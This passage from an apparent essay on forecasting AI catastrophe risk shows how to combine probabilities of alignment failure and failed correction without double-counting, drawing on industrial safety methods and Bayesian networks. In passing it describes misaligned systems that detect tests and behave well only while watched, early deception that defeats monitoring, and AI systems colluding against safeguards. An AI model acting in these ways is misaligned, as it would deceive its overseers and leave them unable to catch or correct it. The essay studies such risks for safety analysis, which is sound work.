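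An optimist can therefore say that the incidents of 2026 improved the odds of correction, but must still accept that the total risk went up. To argue that it went down, the optimist needs different numbers. If the probability of seeing failures were 0.6 when catastrophe is coming and 0.7 when it isn't, seeing them would lower the risk from 0.20 to 0.176. But a year without failures would then have raised it to 0.25. Someone who would have taken a quiet 2026 as proof that alignment was going well can't use these numbers.

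The same applies to a pessimist who takes the attack on Hugging Face as a sign of doom and plans to treat a quiet 2027 as a sign that the agents have learned to hide. If new failures would raise the total risk, their absence has to lower it, at least slightly. Cotra's position is consistent with this if she finds a quiet year reassuring, but only faintly. A pessimist could become more worried during a quiet year for another reason, such as learning that companies had stopped monitoring their tests, but then the evidence would be the lack of monitoring.

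Anyone who expected the failures should revise their estimates less in response. In 2021, Carlsmith already expected warning shots, so seeing some should hardly change his estimate. He can learn more from things he was unsure about, such as whether staff would stop a test after an alert.

A quiet year, with no publicly known AI failures, is more reassuring if companies have to report their failures. At present they decide for themselves, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out, though OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty. In the table, people see failures in 80 percent of the worlds where alignment fails and in 50 percent of the others. If each failure had only an even chance of becoming public, the probability of a quiet year would be 60 percent where alignment fails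 and 75 percent where it doesn't. A quiet year would then lower P(M) from 0.40 only to 0.35, compared with 0.21 under full reporting. A public failure would be as informative as before, because its probability would halve in both cases, from 80 to 40 percent and from 50 to 25 percent. A reporting law that companies obeyed would thus make quiet years much stronger evidence for optimists and pessimists alike.

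## Rules that prevent both errors

An estimator who sees a public AI failure, or a year without one, must decide which probability to change and by how much. The following procedure guards against counting the same reason for optimism or pessimism twice when making or revising an estimate.

1. Choose the moment that separates alignment failure from failed correction, and assign every corrective event to one side of it.
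2. Before judging P(U|M), write down how alignment failed despite the safeguards.
3. Name the cause that the two failures share, estimate both failures for each value of that cause, and add up the results.
4. Reverse the order of the premises and check that both orders give the same product.
5. Apply a new observation once, to the joint risk, and only then divide the change between the two factors.
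6. Make no later adjustment for correlation that the conditional probabilities already include.

The running example, which uses invented numbers, can show what each rule does. In it, early warnings work (W) with probability 0.6, P(M) is 0.30, P(U|M) is 0.68, and the joint risk is 0.204.

### Fixing the line between the premises

If deployment is the dividing line between alignment and correction, a fault that testers catch counts towards alignment and a recall counts towards correction. Suppose that in 60 of the 300 worlds where alignment fails, the developer notices the failure within days of release and withdraws the system. Those 60 are among the 96 worlds where correction works.

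An estimator could instead draw the line between alignment and correction a month after release and treat a quick withdrawal as late testing. Alignment then fails in only 240 worlds and correction fails in 204 of them, so P(U|M) is 0.85 and the product is still 0.204.

Mixing the two calculations produces errors. Multiplying 0.24 by 0.68 gives 0.163, a fifth below the correct 0.204, because the quick withdrawals are counted both as prevented failures and as corrected ones. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.85 gives 0.255, a quarter too high, because the withdrawals are counted as neither.

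Any moment will do as long as it stays fixed, so the vagueness of "deployment" matters little when one person makes the whole estimate, but more when a reader combines P(M) from one forecaster with P(U|M) from another, because the two may have different moments in mind.

### Describing the failure first

To judge P(U|M), the estimator should first write a few sentences about how a misaligned system came into use. In one such story, the system recognised when it was being tested and behaved well, the company saw nothing wrong, and a rival was weeks from releasing its own model. An estimator who has written this will find it hard to assume that the same company will spot the problem a month later. This counters the habit of judging society's response as if the world were typical.

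A single story can also make an estimate too pessimistic. Someone who imagines only the hidden fault will put the chance of failed correction at 0.8, and the joint risk at 0.24 instead of 0.204. In 60 of the 300 worlds where alignment fails, warnings worked and somebody released a dangerous system anyway, perhaps through an ordinary mistake, and correction fails in only a fifth of those 60. The estimator therefore needs at least one story of each kind, weighted by how common it is.

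This rule depends on the estimator's imagination. A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, and alignment may fail in a way that nobody wrote down.

### Adding up over the shared cause

Once the estimator has named the shared cause, the joint risk is a sum over its values:

P(M and U) = P(W) × P(M|W) × P(U|M,W) + P(not W) × P(M|not W) × P(U|M,not W)

In the running example this is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.204. Each number describes one kind of world, so the estimator never has to guess how far an imagined alignment failure should lower P(W), which is the step that people do badly.

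Carlsmith asked for something like this in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wanted Soares to restate his pessimism for worlds where AI improves more slowly, or where it is harder for one system to overpower everyone else. Soares's published reply gives no figures for those worlds, though he would offer much better odds if advanced AI arrived after 2070. If he gave a probability for each kind of world and figures for both premises within it, readers could see how much of his 77 percent depends on speed.

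The rule is weakest when the estimator doesn't know about a shared cause. For example, the leading developers might work in secret in half of all worlds, which would make both failures more likely, and the estimator might overlook this.

| Warnings | Developers | Worlds | P(M) | P(U) | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Secretive | 300 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 13.5 |
| Work | Open | 300 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
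| Don't work | Secretive | 200 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 152 |
| Don't work | Open | 200 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 52 |
| All | All | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 219 |

The averages for worlds with and without working warnings are the same as before, so the estimator still gets 0.204, which is 7 percent below the true figure of 0.219. Someone who named no shared cause would get 0.132, which is 40 percent too low. Naming the main cause therefore removes most of the error, but the estimator can't tell from the arithmetic that a second cause exists.

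### Asking the question backwards

A forecaster can also check an estimate by starting with correction. In the running example, this means multiplying P(U) = 0.44 by P(M|U) = 0.46, the probability of alignment failure in a society known to be bad at correcting such failures.

A forecaster who answers 0.30, the overall rate, implies that badly prepared societies are no more likely than others to deploy a misaligned system. If the same forecaster gave 0.68 for P(U|M), the two orders of multiplication produce 0.204 and 0.132, so at least one of the answers has to change.

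The check also applies to pessimistic estimates. Raising P(U|M) to 0.85 implies a joint risk of 0.255, and therefore P(M|U) = 0.58. If 0.58 looks too high, then either 0.85 is too high or P(U) is too low.

The check can't catch a forecaster who ignores the link in both directions. Answers of 0.44 for P(U|M) and 0.30 for P(M|U) give 0.132 either way, so the numbers agree but are both wrong. The forecaster then has to ask whether a society's readiness really is no evidence about its developers. The check is also useless if the forecaster works out the reversed answer from the original one, so it is better to ask on another day or ask someone else.

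### New evidence and later adjustments

In an earlier version of the example, companies' accounts of contained failures raised P(W) from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose such accounts appear in 90 percent of worlds where warnings work and 40 percent of worlds where they don't. Warnings don't work in nearly all the catastrophic worlds, so the accounts appear in about 41 percent of those worlds, compared with 68 percent of all others. The likelihood ratio for catastrophe is 0.41 / 0.68, or about 0.61, so updating on the accounts lowers the joint risk from 0.296 to 0.204.

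That is a fall of 31 percent, which must be divided between the two factors. Once P(M) has fallen to 0.30, P(U|M) must be 0.204 / 0.30 = 0.68. An estimator who felt encouraged about both premises and cut each by 31 percent would get 0.141. Fixing the total first prevents this error, for bad news as well as good.

The likelihood ratio is a judgement, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to compare with other outcomes. The estimator also has to decide what counts as one observation. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application*, reviewed risk calculations for British fuel depots and warned that reliability figures from one source often reappear in others, so two identical values may be a single measurement. Similarly, Hugging Face's disclosure, several accounts by OpenAI and an outside investigation all describe the same attack on Hugging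 Face, though the later documents add details.

After this, the estimator should leave the conditional number alone, since it already includes the correlation between the premises. Chambers and Pearson describe a case where adjusting twice makes an estimate too optimistic. A depot's record of human errors already reflects its precautions, so an analyst who lowers the error rate again because of those precautions counts them twice. Similarly, an AI company's record of faults that reached users already reflects its testing.

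It is a mistake not to adjust an estimate that is labeled conditional but was made without assuming the condition. Asking the question backwards will reveal some of these cases, and so will writing down the causes that went into the estimate.

### Layers of protection in industry

Safety engineers also multiply failure probabilities, and they have a rule about which ones can be multiplied. In the 1990s the Center for Chemical Process Safety and companies including Dow developed *layer of protection analysis*, or LOPA. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains the method. The analyst chooses one accident, such as a fuel tank overflowing, and estimates how many times a year each possible cause occurs. The analyst multiplies these frequencies by the chance that each layer of protection, such as an alarm or an automatic valve,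 fails when needed. If the result is above the target, the site needs more protection.

In Chambers's example, workers carry out 50 fills a year and select the wrong tank once in 200 fills, so the mistake happens 0.25 times a year. If two layers of protection each fail one time in ten, an invented figure, the tank overflows 0.0025 times a year, or once in 400 years. Chambers recommends adding up the frequencies for every credible cause, because analysts who look only at the worst one tend to underestimate the protection needed.

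LOPA uses each layer's overall failure rate, the same shortcut that produces double-counting in AI estimates. This is valid only if the layers are independent, so BS EN 61511, a standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires engineers to show that a layer has "no potential for common cause or common mode failure" with any other layer they claim. The standard allows layers to share a part if that part is far less likely to fail than the rest of the layers, though Chambers and Pearson think this would be difficult to demonstrate.

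Analysts often fail to meet the independence requirement. After a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded at England's Buncefield depot in December 2005, operators of similar depots sent LOPA studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them, seven in detail. It found that many failed to show independence, often because two layers seemed to rely on the same level sensor or controller. The review gives no exact count and was based only on documents the companies supplied.

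One company listed a failure of its automatic tank gauge as a cause of overfilling. It then gave the alarm connected to that gauge a 70 percent chance of preventing an overflow. When the gauge fails, the alarm fails too, so the chance should have been zero for that cause.

Several studies also counted low staffing more than once. They used it to reduce the chance that anyone would be in the danger area, then to reduce the chance of a death, and it indirectly affected the chance of detecting the overflow. But an overflow is also easier to miss when few staff are on site. Low staffing resembles evidence that lowers P(M) while raising P(U|M).

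Chambers and Pearson report that a second review, of studies the regulator requested under new guidance from December 2009, still found inconsistent treatment of dependence. In one study, a worker read the tank gauge and a colleague confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The analysts gave each an error rate of one in a thousand and multiplied the rates to get one in a million. But people who work together tend to make related mistakes, and the guidance suggests that a second check may add little or nothing. The true rate could therefore be close to one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than the study's figure.

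Chambers and Pearson advise analysts to treat the factors as a sequence and estimate each one assuming those before it. For example, the chance of a death should be the chance given that people are in the danger area when the cloud explodes. They also recommend a review by someone who took no part in the study. That advice matters even more for AI forecasters, who have no binding standard or inspector. If engineers with both still make this mistake, a forecaster who only intends to condition each estimate on the earlier ones will probably make it too.

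Insisting on strict independence can also make a risk estimate too pessimistic. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) uses a long-distance gas pipeline to show both errors. Treating partly dependent layers as independent may be too optimistic, while giving them no credit is pessimistic. Someone estimating AI risk makes the pessimistic error by refusing to let one hopeful fact lower the probability of both premises.

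In a presentation on LOPA, HSE (2016) also says that the method doesn't suit complex systems with many dependent failures, and that independence is hard to demonstrate when the operator who runs a process must also respond to its alarms. AI companies are in a similar position because they build a model, monitor it and decide whether to withdraw it. Under those conditions, an estimator can't require alignment and correction to be independent and has to estimate how strongly they depend on each other.

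### The beta-factor model

Engineers who can't rule out shared failures often estimate them with the *beta-factor model*. It divides a component's failures into those that happen separately and those from a cause that disables its partners as well. Beta (β) is the fraction that are shared. For two safeguards that each fail with probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If each safeguard fails 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent (β = 0), both fail 0.01 percent of the time. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared (β = 0.1), both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.11 percent, which is roughly eleven times as often.

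| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 1× |
| 5% | 0.059% | 6× |
| 10% | 0.108% | 11× |
| 12% | 0.128% | 13× |
| 20% | 0.206% | 21× |

Extra safeguards don't help much once shared failures dominate. With β at 10 percent, Dung and Mai's ten hypothetical safeguards, which each fail 10 percent of the time, would all fail together about 1 percent of the time, and three would do almost as well.

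Engineers can check β against records. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend values of 11 to 20 percent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in an industry handbook. For emergency shutdown valves, the figure rises from 5 to 12 percent, which roughly doubles the chance that two such valves fail together. They conclude that earlier predictions for systems with backups may have been too optimistic.

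Under the same model, if 12 percent of alignment failures came from a cause that also defeated correction, and the rest were unrelated to correction, the joint risk in the running example would be 0.147. Assuming independence gives 0.132, which is only a tenth too low. The error is much smaller than for the valves because both AI failures are already common in the example, so they often coincide by chance. A forecaster who puts each failure at 1 percent would make a much larger proportional error by ignoring the link. The running example's own link is far stronger than the valves', equivalent to a shared fraction of about 52 percent.

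The beta-factor model treats a common cause as disabling everything it affects, whereas racing companies or missed warnings only make failures more likely. It is better to model the causes that the estimator can name and keep the general allowance for unnamed ones, as the IAEA advises for nuclear plants. An estimator could assume that in some fraction of alignment failures an unknown cause also defeats correction. At 5 percent, P(U|M) rises from 0.68 to 0.696 and the joint risk to 0.209. About 16 percent would have covered the effect of the secrecy that the estimator overlooked. The allowance is a guess, but because it is a separate number, readers can dispute it and the estimator can lower it after naming another cause.

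### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai take a first step towards finding common causes of failure in AI safety. They rate seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as sudden jumps in AI ability, early deception, and AI systems colluding.

Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision all fit easily into current training methods, and they have almost the same weaknesses. All three are vulnerable to sudden jumps, early deception, tasks that are as hard to check as to do, good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations, and *emergent misalignment*, where narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. An estimator who lowers P(M) separately for each technique is probably counting much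 of the same protection three times.

Other combinations share fewer weaknesses. In *debate*, two AIs argue before a human judge. *Representation engineering* alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Debate could expose a deceptive system but is vulnerable to collusion, while representation engineering has the opposite strengths. In Dung and Mai's ratings, the only weakness the two definitely share is that good behaviour may not carry over from training. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

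These ratings can't give a value for β, because they record only whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition, not how often that condition occurs. A technique with two common weaknesses could be worse than one with five rare ones. The ratings are also judgement calls. Dung and Mai's text and table are inconsistent about whether deception threatens iterated amplification, a method in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs.

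The analysis also mostly concerns M. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, safety tests and government measures, which make up much of correction. An estimator could extend their table by rating these safeguards against the same conditions. Early deception, for instance, would weaken monitoring that relies on a model's visible behaviour, but wouldn't stop a government from cutting off the model's chips. Conditions that defeat both a training method and a later safeguard are the shared causes to include in P(U|M).

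### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* applies the same idea to a whole argument. It is a diagram in which each circle stands for an uncertain fact and an arrow from one circle to another shows a direct influence. Each circle has a table giving its probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of the matching entries:

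P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | its parents) × P(X₂ | its parents) × … × P(Xₙ | its parents)

The parents of a fact are the facts with arrows leading to it. In the running example, one arrow runs from W to M and another from W to U. The network needs five numbers: 0.6 for W, 0.1 and 0.6 for M, and 0.2 and 0.8 for U. Leaving out an arrow between M and U makes explicit the assumption that W is their only link. A critic who disagrees can add an arrow and say what it represents.

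*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automatically turning written arguments into such networks, uses Carlsmith's report as its main example. An earlier project, MTAIR, had already built his argument into a larger software model of AI risk. Converting his six premises into a network doesn't by itself remove double-counting, because the network only restates his conditional probabilities. To reduce it, the network needs separate nodes for the shared causes, as Nanda suggested for warning shots.

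Each shared cause added to the model requires more judgements. Carlsmith's total needs six numbers. With one shared cause that is either present or absent, it needs 13, two for each premise and one for the cause. With two unrelated causes it needs 26. Few forecasters have a separate opinion on each of 26 questions about AI risk, so many of the numbers would be guesses.

Exact calculation also doesn't protect against wrong inputs, because a program can process incorrect figures without flagging an error. The six figures that the thesis chapter attributes to Carlsmith's argument don't match those in his report, and they multiply to 6.4 percent, although the chapter gives the total as about 5 percent.

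Forecasters can work with smaller diagrams. The thesis chapter describes *conditional trees* from the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts estimate the risk of extinction if some earlier event happens and if it doesn't. The experts first put the risk at 17 percent. They gave a 54 percent chance to a power-seeking warning shot by 2050. They put the risk at 23.4 percent if it happened and 10.5 percent if it didn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two risks average 17.5 percent, close to the starting figure, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

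Another question concerned a warning shot by 2030 that the researchers called an "administrative disempowerment". The experts gave it a 37 percent chance and put the risk at 31.6 percent if it happened and 14.3 percent if it didn't. The weighted average is 20.7 percent, well above 17 percent. Combining several people's answers can produce such a gap even if each person is consistent, but the gap is a reason to ask each expert to check that their own answers are consistent.

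In both cases the experts treated a warning shot as bad news overall. Their figures show how much the joint risk should change, but not how to divide that change between alignment and correction. To divide it, the researchers would also have to ask the experts about one of those factors separately.

### How reliable the numbers could be

Hauge and colleagues had 279 dangerous failures of shutdown valves to study, whereas nobody has seen an alignment failure of the kind that M describes. Even for valves, β depends on the method used to calculate it from the failure counts. Common causes affected 68 of the 279 failures, or 24 percent, but the recommended β is 12 percent. Rates also varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment. A β for AI would be much less certain, and there is no good reason to use the valve figure for it.

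Forecasters can still ask for the conditional probability directly. In a forecasting site's question reproduced in the thesis chapter, forecasters gave a 75 percent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. They also gave a 95 percent chance that someone would shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050. The 75 percent estimate is closer to P(U|M), although a policy response can be insufficient without the damage becoming irreversible. The 95 percent estimate mostly concerns systems that people can still control.

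Developers could also measure part of the link by planting known faults in test models, letting one team search for them, and then seeing how many of the missed faults a separate monitoring team finds. That would give a detection rate for faults that testers missed, which is the rate to use in the estimate. Real faults might be harder to find than planted ones, so the result would probably be an upper limit.

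A rough figure for the link is better than none. In the running example, warnings worked in 20 percent of the worlds where alignment failed. Suppose the estimator knows only that the figure is between 10 and 40 percent. The joint risk is then between 0.168 and 0.222. Ignoring the link gives 0.132, which is further from the correct 0.204 than any value in that range.
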